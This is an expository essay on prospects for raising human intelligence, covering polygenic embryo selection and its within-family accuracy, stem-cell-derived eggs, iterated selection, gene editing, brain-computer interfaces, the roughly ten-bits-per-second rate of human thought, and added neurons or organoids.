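A clinic has to rank embryos that have the same parents, which is harder than ranking strangers. Some of a polygenic score's accuracy among strangers comes from differences between families, which don't help to rank siblings. If one ancestry group is richer and better schooled than another, variants that happen to be common in that group will predict high test results. Parents' genes can also affect the home they provide, so a child who inherits a variant may also grow up with more books. People often have children with partners of similar ability, which concentrates favourable variants in the same families and makes each variant's effect look larger than it is.

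These differences don't help in choosing between siblings, who share their parents, ancestry and usually their home. Siblings differ genetically by chance, because each receives a random half of each parent's DNA. Family-based studies use this as a natural experiment. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025) combined such data from 17 groups of participants and found that factors other than the direct effects of a person's own DNA contributed substantially to the usual genetic associations for 27 of 34 traits.

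Estimates of how much accuracy remains within families vary a lot. The twin study used 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins and tested whether the twin with the higher polygenic score also did better. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) compared 4,968 British children while holding their parents' scores constant, and again found that the score predicted IQ less well than it did in the general population.

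The highest within-family figure comes from a company that sells the polygenic score it tested. Its researchers studied 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. Among unrelated people, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with a 0.41 standard deviation increase in the test result. Between siblings the figure was 0.36, about an eighth lower. The researchers arrived at 0.45 after correcting for the unreliability of the tests and adding a smaller American sample.

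This result calls for caution because the company withheld its algorithm, so nobody else can check the score's accuracy. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless it gave the details. However, the researchers found a similar pattern with a score built from public data. They also left educational attainment out of their score because it predicts poorly within families, while the estimate of one half covers both educational and cognitive outcomes. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it, since Malawsky and colleagues found a clear drop even for a score meant to capture only the cognitive part of education.

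Ancestry also limits the scores. The company's score was only about two-thirds as predictive in African Americans, and 59% as predictive in East Asian Americans, as in Americans of European descent.

### What choosing the best embryo gains

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implants the one with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is:

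gain = *i* × *a* × *σ*

Here, *i* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy, *a*, is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic values for IQ, and *σ* is the spread of those genetic values among siblings, measured in IQ points.

*σ* can be calculated from the spread of IQ in the whole population, where a standard deviation of 15 points means a variance of 225. If genes whose effects add together account for half of this (a heritability of 0.5), they contribute a variance of 112.5. Half of that variance is between families and half is between siblings within a family, so the variance among siblings is 56.25 and *σ* is its square root, 7.5 points. Siblings' measured IQs vary more than this because of upbringing, chance and testing error, but a clinic cannot select for any of those.

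For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54. A perfect score would therefore gain 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points, and a score with an accuracy of 0.4 would gain 4.6. The gain rises slowly with the number of embryos:

| Embryos | Expected maximum (*i*) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
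| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 9.7 points |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, reached the same result for a perfect score. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples with a sibling spread of 7.5 points, and choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points. The agreement confirms the arithmetic, but both calculations rest on the same assumptions. A heritability of 0.6, which Malawsky and colleagues cite for adults from twin studies, would raise the spread to 8.2 points and the gain to 12.6.

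Published studies compare scores with test results, not with true genetic values, so their correlations must be divided by 0.71 if heritability is 0.5. The company's 0.45 becomes an accuracy of about 0.63, and selecting among ten embryos would then gain roughly 7 IQ points. An academic score that explains 11% of the variance between strangers has a correlation with IQ of 0.33. If that correlation halved within families, the score's accuracy would be about 0.23 and the gain just under 3 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, a paper sceptical of the industry's claims, gives 6 points for ten embryos.

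In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated a smaller gain. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random on a computer and generated ten virtual embryos for each pair. Selecting from ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and selecting from five, a more typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5. They predicted that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain to about 6 points. The company's result, if accurate, is close to that prediction.

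Their other warning, that an average gain is a poor guide to the result for any one child, still applies. In real families with an average of ten grown-up children, the sibling with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of cases, and height is much easier to predict than IQ. Even a score that captured all of the heritability of IQ would leave a margin of 13 to 19 points on either side of its prediction.

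IVF reduces the gain from selection because the top-ranked embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients. Using the best score available in 2016, it estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points for the two groups, compared with about 3 in the ideal case of ten embryos. Better scores would raise these estimates, but couples with few embryos would still gain little.

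Companies including Herasight and Nucleus sell embryo scores in the United States. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a clinic may use it, and companies face little pressure to disclose the studies behind their products. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) notes that such screening is not part of standard care and that professional societies do not consider it ready. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, which rules out choosing embryos by IQ.

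### Eggs from stem cells

The supply of eggs is the main limit on ordinary embryo selection. Doctors cannot safely collect hundreds from one woman, but a laboratory might be able to grow them. Technicians would take skin or blood cells, return them to a stem-cell state, multiply them and turn them into eggs. A couple could then choose from hundreds of embryos.

The formula predicts a gain of only about 23 IQ points from selecting the best of 500 embryos with a perfect score, and about 14 with the company's score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a more optimistic estimate of one to two standard deviations (15 to 30 points) in practice. Each additional embryo adds to the cost of testing but raises the expected gain by less than the one before.

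The missing step is making a healthy human egg. A stem cell has to halve its chromosomes correctly and acquire the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and an embryo needs both sets to develop normally. Benson-Tilsen regards getting these marks right as the main bottleneck for all the strong methods that work on embryos.

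Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but no team is known to have produced a human baby. Conception, a California company, is working on human eggs. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different method, placing the nuclei of skin cells in donated eggs and prompting them to discard half their chromosomes. The resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also needs a donated egg for each embryo, so it would not remove the shortage even if it worked.

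### Selection over many generations in a dish

Once laboratories could make both eggs and sperm from stem cells, they would not have to stop after one round of selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the method in 2009. It has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
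3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another group of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes have accumulated.

Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the second step, which means many generations of selection could take less time than one child takes to grow up. If every round gained as much as the first, choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten rounds would add 46 IQ points with a predictor accuracy of 0.4, or 115 points with a perfect predictor.

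The true gains would be smaller because each round of selection reduces the genetic variation available to the next. The score would also become less accurate. It relies partly on variants that lie near the ones affecting intelligence, and each new generation reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs. A laboratory could collect new data and update the score, but it would have to wait for people with the new combinations to grow up.

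Breeding from a small group would also bring harmful recessive variants together, so the process needs many donors or has to devote some of its selection to removing those variants. The resulting children might be only distantly related to the parents who raise them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the process would cost $1 million to $100 million, which one programme could spread over many children.

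A proposed variant, iterated meiotic selection, would use cells in a dish instead of embryos. The cells would go through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, and technicians would choose the best resulting cells and fuse them into new ones. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could shift the score by ten standard deviations within a few months, for about $100,000. The estimate assumes that someone will find a way to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture, which nobody has done yet.

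These methods account for most of the difference between modest and dramatic forecasts. In the abstract of their paper, quoted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought that adding eggs and sperm made from stem cells could bring "very large changes". Iterated selection remains a proposal in 2026 because it requires repeatedly making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which does not yet work in humans.

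### Editing an embryo

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already carry, whereas editing could add others. A tool such as CRISPR uses a short strand of genetic material to find a chosen site in the DNA, which it then cuts or rewrites. *Embryo editing* calculated from 2015 data that changing the 15 variants with the largest apparent effects would add 6.35 IQ points, and that changing 15 more would bring the total to about 14 points.

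Those figures are probably much too high. Variants that rank highest in a small study often do so partly by luck, and their estimated effects shrink in larger studies. Some of the 30 may also have no effect themselves and only lie near the variant that does. Editing one of these markers without changing the causal variant would expose the child to the risks of editing with no benefit.

Geneticists would therefore still have to identify the variants that actually affect the brain, and engineers would have to learn to change dozens or hundreds of them without damaging the rest of the genome. Each edit carries some risk of altering the wrong site or breaking a chromosome, and a mistake early in development would spread to much of the body.

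The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. He had tried to disable a single gene to protect twin girls from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Britain prohibits it too. In the United States, Congress has used spending bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, nonetheless announced research on embryo editing in 2025. Both said they aim to prevent disease, which requires far fewer changes than raising intelligence would.

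Cloning and whole-genome synthesis would both avoid editing altogether. A clone has almost the same DNA as its donor, so copying an exceptionally able person requires no polygenic score or list of causal variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the possible gain at three to four standard deviations, but a clone could not be expected to exceed its donor. Alternatively, chemists might build an entire genome with the best variant known at every site. The same source estimated that this would cost about $1 billion, with no guarantee that the result would be free of errors.

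### Editing an adult brain

Editing an adult's genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and the adult could consent. Pearce's prediction that people will repeatedly edit their own genes depends on editing adults. Viruses or tiny fatty particles would have to carry the editing enzymes past the blood-brain barrier and into billions of neurons.

Doctors in Philadelphia used a custom-made gene editor in 2025 to treat a baby with a rare metabolic disease. The particles carrying the editor went to the liver, which readily takes them up from the blood. Nobody has tried to raise intelligence this way. Laws against heritable editing generally don't cover changes to an adult's brain cells, so regulators would treat such an attempt as gene therapy and ask whether the benefit justified the risk to a healthy person.

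Even with perfect delivery, an adult would gain only part of what the same edits would give an embryo. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is forming. By adulthood, some have switched off, long connections are in place and the most intense periods of learning have ended. In practice, the treatment would also miss some cells. Benson-Tilsen therefore sets an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations. No experiment supports this number, and the true ceiling could be close to zero if most of the useful variants act before birth.

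### How far the gains could go

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded an embryo-testing company, made the boldest estimate in 2014. He assumed that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and that inheriting the better version of each is like a coin toss. People would then have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, which Hsu translated into an IQ of over 1,000. He acknowledged that IQ scores may mean nothing at that level.

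Benson-Tilsen sets a much lower target of seven standard deviations, an IQ of 205. On a normal curve, about one person in 10¹² reaches this level, and only about a tenth that many humans have ever lived. He wants many such people because he thinks today's population cannot solve in time the philosophical problems that advanced AI raises. He does not aim higher because going further from normal human development adds unnecessary risk.

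The lower target needs surprisingly few changes by Hsu's arithmetic. With a heritability of 0.5, each variant is worth about 0.2 IQ points, so a gain of 105 points takes about 500 extra favourable variants. The person would have 5,500 favourable variants instead of 5,000, all of them already common among healthy people. Reaching Hsu's limit would take ten times as many changes and produce a genome unlike that of anyone who has lived.

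Reaching even the lower target with current scores would require far more selection. Benson-Tilsen notes that existing scores explain over 12% of the variance. He calculates that shifting such a score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 50 points, to a level that roughly one person in 2,000 reaches today. His calculation uses the score's accuracy among strangers. If half of that accuracy disappears within families, the gain falls to about 25 points, whereas with the company's figure it would be nearly 70. The disagreement over sibling accuracy makes little difference to a couple with five embryos, but it changes the expected gain from a programme of repeated selection by more than 40 points.

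Researchers estimate the genetic score's weights from people who mostly lie within two or three standard deviations of the average, and the same linear relationship may not hold at seven. Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism, because selection has repeatedly moved traits far beyond where they began. Modern meat chickens grow to about four times the weight of 1950s birds of the same age. But breeders raise and measure the animals in every generation, whereas iterated selection would run for ten generations on the score alone, so a mistake might not be discovered until after a child was born.

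**Interactions between genes.** The calculations assume that a variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person carries. This works reasonably well in the general population, where any unusual combination is rare and its effects average out. Heavy selection, however, deliberately produces an unusual combination. Two variants that each speed up the growth of connections might be helpful separately but harmful together. One counterargument is that 500 changes among 10,000 is still a small departure from normal, so adding up the individual effects should remain approximately accurate. That is plausible for Benson-Tilsen's target but gives almost no support to Hsu's.

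**Linked traits.** Many genes affect more than one trait, so selecting for IQ could also change mental health. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's proposal called it a recipe for "highly intelligent, highly depressed" people. The company checked its score against 20 psychological traits in over 5,000 American children. Higher scores were mostly associated with fewer problems, including fewer symptoms of psychosis and attention deficit, and the company found no significant increase in autistic traits.

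Choice of partner may create some of the genetic links between traits. If clever people often had children with tall people, the children would tend to inherit both sets of variants, and the two traits would seem to share causes. The family-based study of 34 traits found that this had exaggerated the genetic overlap between 22 pairs. Selection for intelligence thus seems unlikely to do much psychological harm within the normal range. For more extreme genomes, a clinic could include health in the score, though this would reduce the gain in IQ.

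### Why evolution has not done it already

Another objection is that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably brings no net benefit to reproduction. Any change that raises intelligence must then either have a hidden drawback or be one that evolution could not have made. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, a name that recalls the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence collapses.

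Natural selection seems able to produce favourable combinations of common genetic variants. Steady selection over thousands of years could have raised average intelligence a long way, as breeders have greatly changed traits in chickens. Because average intelligence did not rise further, greater intelligence probably had drawbacks. A larger or more active brain needs more food, a larger head makes birth more dangerous, and a longer childhood delays reproduction.

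Some of these drawbacks matter much less today, because food is cheap in rich countries and surgeons can deliver a baby with a large head. Natural selection also favours only traits that help people leave more descendants. It would work against a change that made people better at mathematics but slightly less likely to have children, though many parents might accept it.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's proposal also argues that the law assumes evolution has finished. If people were competing to outwit one another, intelligence could have been rising all along and had too little time to rise further. Rare mutations that damage genes provide some evidence that evolution is unfinished. Malawsky and colleagues found that children who carry more of them tend to have lower IQs. Natural selection removes such mutations, but new ones keep appearing, so correcting them might raise intelligence with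 almost no downside. The gain would probably be small for most people, since rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes explain only about 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance.

Algernon's law is therefore a good reason to expect side effects, particularly from genetic changes not found in any healthy person. It is a weaker objection to raising someone's intelligence to the level of very able people, because their existence shows that a human body can support that level. There is no such evidence for intelligence above that of the most able people alive.

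### Superintelligence or very able people

The most intelligent of eight billion people should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, if the normal curve holds that far out. Benson-Tilsen's target is about 0.7 standard deviations higher, or ten IQ points. One person at that level would not greatly outperform the best human minds, and so would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

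A weakness of the comparison is that IQ measures rank, so the scores don't show how much better a person with an IQ of 205 thinks than a person with an IQ of 195. Test designers also have almost nobody with an IQ above about 160 to calibrate their tests on. Ten points at the top might make a barely noticeable difference, or they might let one person solve a problem that nobody else can.

Genetic enhancement could have a larger effect on the number of such people. A programme that produced ten thousand people at this level would create an unprecedented group. If they had the training and organisation to work together, the group would fit the biological version of collective superintelligence that Bostrom described. A superintelligent individual would need gains much closer to Hsu's end of the scale, where the assumption that effects simply add together has the least support.

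## Cyborgisation: connecting brains to digital systems

Cyborgisation adds to an adult brain, mainly through brain-computer interfaces, whereas genetic enhancement mostly benefits people who have not yet been born. Healthy people can already use software through a screen and keyboard, so an implant is only worth the surgery for them if a direct connection does something that eyes and hands cannot.

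### From a neuron to a cursor

Suppose a woman paralysed by a broken neck wants to move a cursor to the left. When she tries to move her hand, neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the direction she intends. The signal never reaches her hand, but electrodes in the cortex can pick it up.

Each time a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it changes for about a millisecond, and an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. The implant counts these spikes on every electrode, typically in windows of a few hundredths of a second, and sends the counts to a computer. A program called a decoder then works out the intended movement. The simplest decoders use a weighted sum:

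*v* = *Wr* + *b*

Here *r* is the list of firing rates, *v* is the velocity the cursor should have, and *W* and *b* are numbers the program learns. To provide training data, the woman tries to follow a moving cursor while the computer records her brain activity. Once the decoder is running, she watches the cursor and corrects its movement, as she would with a mouse. Speech decoders work similarly, except that they estimate which sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

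The number of electrodes limits how much an implant can detect. The implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. This is enough to control a cursor because many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same movement. Nobody knows how many electrodes it would take to follow a chain of reasoning.

Each additional electrode inserted into the brain tears small blood vessels and kills some cells, and the scar tissue that forms around it can push healthy neurons out of range. Electrodes that rest on the brain's surface do less harm, but each picks up the combined activity of thousands of cells.

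The signal also drifts. If an electrode shifts by a few hundredths of a millimetre, it may record a different neuron, and the decoder's learned weights no longer fit. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the electrode threads pulled out of the brain within weeks of surgery. The company compensated by changing its decoder.

A decoder fitted to one person is of little use to anyone else, because the electrodes lie beside different cells. Fitting a decoder for movement is fairly easy, since researchers know which way they asked the person to move and can match the neural activity to that. Abstract thought is much harder because researchers have no independent record of what the person was thinking from moment to moment.

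### From software back to a neuron

A program writes to the brain by turning information, such as the pressure on a robot's fingertip, into a pattern of small electrical pulses. The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and the person may feel a touch or see a spot of light. But the current spreads and also activates fibres passing through the area, so an electrode can't stimulate single neurons as precisely as it can record them. Strong pulses may injure tissue or trigger a seizure. Each pulse also briefly drowns out the signals being recorded, which makes it hard to read and write at once.

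Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, lists this coarse stimulation among the main limits of current devices, along with noisy recordings, poor long-term stability and slow feedback. But even crude signals can help a great deal. When researchers stimulated a paralysed man's cortex to give him a sense of touch, he took roughly half as long to pick up and move objects with a robotic arm.

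Sight has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister noted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of work every patient with a retinal implant was still legally blind, and that the leading manufacturers had gone out of business. The outlook has improved since then. In a trial published in 2025, doctors implanted PRIMA, a 378-pixel chip, in 38 people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 who returned after a year, 26 could read noticeably more of an eye chart. Neuralink is preparing Blindsight, an implant that would bypass the eyes and stimulate the visual cortex.

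### What implants have done for people so far

Public discussion often confuses three aims: restoring a lost ability, controlling a device faster, and thinking better. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines an enhancement as something that improves a person beyond the normal range or gives them an ability that other people lack. By this definition, a paralysed man who moves a cursor by thought already has an enhancement, since nobody else can do it, even though he reasons no better than before.

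The table gives some of the main published results in people. The handwriting, speech and memory results come from academic trials, while the cursor figure comes from Neuralink itself.

| Task | Participants | Speed or effect | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor (2026) | One of the fastest of Neuralink's 21 | Over 10 bits a second | Already deducted from the score |
| Imagined handwriting (2021) | One man with a spinal injury | 90 characters a minute | About 6% of characters before autocorrection |
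| Attempted speech (2023) | One woman with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis | 62 words a minute | About 24% of words |
| Attempted speech (2024) | One man with ALS | About 32 words a minute | 2.5% of words |
| Remembering lists of words (2018) | 25 people with epilepsy | About 15% better recall | Not applicable |

**Restoring a lost ability.** The speech results are the most impressive. Both decoders could choose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the 2024 participant, who set his own pace, used his for everyday conversation. English speakers usually talk at about 160 words a minute, so there is still a lot of room to improve. Other devices send the decoded signal back into the body. Neurotech Reports describes five people with spinal injuries who have received an ONWARD Medical system that reads intended movements from the brain and stimulates the spinal cord.

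**Controlling a device faster.** Researchers usually score cursor control by asking the user to click on one highlighted square in a grid:

bits a second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

In a grid of 900 squares (*N* = 900), each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so one click a second with no mistakes would score 9.8 bits per second. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), most people score 8 to 10 with an ordinary mouse. Several Neuralink participants have exceeded this range, including one who passed 10 within his first week. Arbaugh started at 4.6 in 2024 and reached 8 within three months, according to the website Live in the Future. The best users have therefore caught up with people using a mouse, but there is no evidence that they have far surpassed them.

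The cursor scores make typing look faster than it is because the formula treats every square as equally likely, whereas much of the next word in ordinary English is predictable. At 10 bits a second, someone using an on-screen keyboard with 30 keys would select about two letters a second, or 25 words a minute, which is slower than either speech decoder.

**Thinking better.** The memory study is the closest of these results to cognitive enhancement. Its participants already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. A computer learned which patterns of activity meant a word was likely to be forgotten, and stimulated the side of the brain whenever such a pattern appeared. A smaller study in the same year recorded firing patterns in each patient's hippocampus, a region essential for memory, and played them back. It reported improvements of about 35% on picture-memory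 tests. Patients in both studies had epilepsy, which often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have partly repaired a deficit.

No published trial has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's general reasoning. Neuralink has tested its first product only in people with paralysis and, according to Contrary Research, plans to explore enhancement once the technology has proved safe. Musk said in January 2026 that implants would eventually augment intelligence "dramatically", but he was describing an ambition (IBTimes UK, *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, 2026).

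Healthy people can already buy headsets that record brain activity through the scalp. The company BrainCo sold a headband meant to measure and train pupils' attention, and some Chinese schools tried it. Erler and Müller report doubts that such devices measure attention reliably. They add that pupils might concentrate harder simply because they know somebody is watching.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for enhancement rests largely on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries each second. He has argued that people need a direct link to AI because their fingers convey information too slowly. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, reply that fingers are not the limiting factor.

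Some researchers measure how many bits a person needs to complete a task, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

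People are about equally slow at taking information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second. He needed only a little longer to carry out the solution, which suggests that his hands were not the main bottleneck.

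| Activity or channel | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking (average of 17 languages) | 39 |
| Streaming a high-quality video | About 8 million |
| Optic nerve | Up to 100 million |
| Light-sensitive cones in one eye | 1.6 billion |

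The video figure comes from Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, and the other figures come from Zheng and Meister. They estimate the optic nerve's information rate by multiplying a million fibres by 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike. The eye takes in about a hundred million times more information than a person uses. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could download in about five minutes.

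Ten bits a second is only a rough figure, as the rates for speech and reading show. Estimates vary partly because researchers treat predictability differently. At one bit per character, a lecture at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits a second, but the study of 17 languages allowed for less predictability and arrived at 39. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, the head of a rival implant company, puts the ceiling for behaviour at about 50 bits a second, which would still be a tiny fraction of the optic nerve's rate.

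Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the New York Times that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble (Zimmer, 2024). He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, which matter most for reasoning.

People often feel that they have far more thoughts than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They argue that a person could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were available at once. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although checking several at once would be a great advantage.

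Jiang is more cautious, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. A faster stream of plans could exist inside the brain without showing up in behaviour. He doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, partly because brain rhythms have kept almost the same timing across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of thousands. This may be because the brain keeps pace with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. The stable timing is only indirect evidence of how fast people think.

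Better hardware can carry more than 10 bits a second. Paradromics, Angle's company, reports over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, which it says is 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's trials. That figure is a benchmark of the device, not of how fast a patient made choices. The spare capacity would still be useful because richer recordings reduce errors and delays even when the final message is short.

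More detailed recordings also pick up words that a person considered and rejected. Jiang points out that the user still has to select or approve what the device sends, which takes time. An accurate decoder can save some of that time, much as predictive text does on a phone.

The finding is strong evidence against the idea that a faster link would reveal a large amount of unexpressed thought, but it is much weaker evidence about intelligence. A mathematician might spend three years finding a 5,000-character proof that she could type in about eight minutes. A faster connection would save her some of the eight minutes. To shorten the three years, a device would have to change how she thinks or do some of the thinking for her.

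### Bostrom's objections and the replies

Bostrom anticipated much of this in *Superintelligence*. He began with the risks of implanting electrodes in the brain, which can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and the electrodes can also shift after surgery. He cited a study of people with Parkinson's disease in which those with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention, colour naming and verbal memory.

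Newer implants sit in the outer layers of the brain, so their risks may be lower, but too few patients have received them to be sure. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026), relaying a post on X, counts 26 patients by June. Even if none of them had suffered a serious complication, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. A paralysed person might reasonably accept that risk to regain the use of a computer, but a healthy person has much less to gain.

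Bostrom next objected that the eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. This is a tenth of Zheng and Meister's upper limit, but either figure is far more than anyone can use. The visual cortex is also very good at extracting meaning from the data. Supplying more information would hardly help unless the rest of the brain could make sense of it faster. Upgrading everything involved in this would mean replacing nearly the whole brain, which Bostrom concluded is just another way of building artificial intelligence.

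Denser interfaces don't answer this objection, because they add bandwidth to a connection that already has enough. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a post that urges more work on brain interfaces to keep up with AI, also thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought. A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania also doubts that people could handle everything a fast interface might send through them, and would rather have people make the high-level decisions and software do the rest.

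A more promising approach is to write directly to the parts of the cortex that handle concepts, so that the information arrives already processed. Bostrom answered that brains don't store concepts in a standard format. Each person develops their own patterns for abstract ideas, so a device would have to translate every idea into the patterns of one particular brain.

Skills are harder still to transfer. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner. The beginner would still need practice to fit the pattern to their own hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. He thinks stimulation might speed up that practice, and leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts directly into the brain.

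The brain might do the translating itself, because it adapts to new signals. The best example is the cochlear implant, which uses around twenty electrodes to stimulate the hearing nerve. What sounds at first like noise becomes understandable speech for most users after some months, without engineers having to work out how each brain encodes words.

In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested how far monkeys' brains could adapt by connecting them to a cursor and then altering the decoder, which translates brain activity into cursor movement. The monkeys adjusted within hours when the new decoder relied on patterns of activity their brains already produced, but struggled when it required new ones. The same group later found that monkeys could learn new patterns over many days of training. An adult human might therefore learn to use an added device well, but probably at the usual speed of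 human learning.

Finally, Bostrom argued that devices outside the body can provide most of the benefit. This seems right for tasks that amount to asking a question and getting an answer. Implanting a calculator, for example, would save only a second or two per calculation. Erler and Müller make a related distinction between tools and true enhancements. A calculator gives the right answer without making its owner better at mathematics.

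The objection is weaker for a device that would be part of a person's thinking as it happens. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, and a phone doesn't change that, because they have to look away and read it. An implant that let someone hold twenty steps of an argument in mind at once would change how they reason.

Bostrom describes a rat experiment that is a small step in this direction. A chip read activity from one part of the hippocampus and stimulated another part with a clean version of the same pattern. The rats then remembered better than they normally could which of two levers to press. But the chip only had to distinguish two memories, and nobody knows how to extend the method to something as open-ended as the contents of an argument.

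### Adding living neurons

If the difficulty is that electronics and neurons work differently, one solution is to add more neurons. Surgeons can already do this on a small scale. In two trials published in 2025, they placed stem-cell-derived neurons in the brains of 19 people with Parkinson's disease. The cells survived and produced dopamine, the chemical these patients lack.

This was comparatively easy because dopamine works by spreading through a region, so the new cells don't need precise wiring. Neurons meant to improve reasoning would have to connect to the right partners among billions of existing cells, in an adult brain that has largely finished growing its long connections. Adding badly connected neurons could do more harm than having too few.

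Brain organoids would add tissue that is already partly organised. They are small clumps of neural tissue, grown from stem cells, that form some of the structures of a developing brain. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, a report on a November 2025 meeting, says the largest contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee has. It would take at least 43,000 such organoids to match the number of neurons in a human brain.

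Organoids have no blood vessels, so they stop growing at a few millimetres, when oxygen can no longer reach the centre. Researchers can get around this by joining several into an "assembloid", though most of these combine only two to four types, or by transplanting an organoid into an animal, whose blood vessels then supply it. In rodents, the transplanted human neurons have survived for years, formed two-way connections with the host's neurons and responded to things the animal sensed. These experiments show that added tissue can join a working brain, but not that it would make a healthy human brain more intelligent.

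Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, formally models what such additions might achieve. The natural brain has capacity Φ and the organoid adds ΔΦ, so the enhanced person has Φ + ΔΦ. In the model, ΔΦ can grow without limit given good enough technology. Electronic devices can also grow without limit, but the brain can exchange only as much information with them as it can process itself. Kitamura argues that this restricts what a person with only an electronic interface could genuinely consent to, and therefore favours combining electronic interfaces with organoids.

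The model's most important conclusion is built into its assumptions. It limits the flow of information between the brain and a machine but not between the brain and an organoid, whose capacity it simply adds to the total. Yet an organoid also has to communicate with the brain through a finite number of nerve fibres. If a billion extra neurons had only a thousand connections to the brain, they would be more like a separate small brain than an enlargement of the original one.

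Some engineers hope to use living cells to increase the number of connections. Science Corporation, the Californian company behind the PRIMA chip, has used mice to test implants that carry neurons on their surface. The neurons grow into the brain and form synapses, while the electronics stay outside the brain and control the neurons with light. This avoids pushing thousands of electrodes into the tissue.

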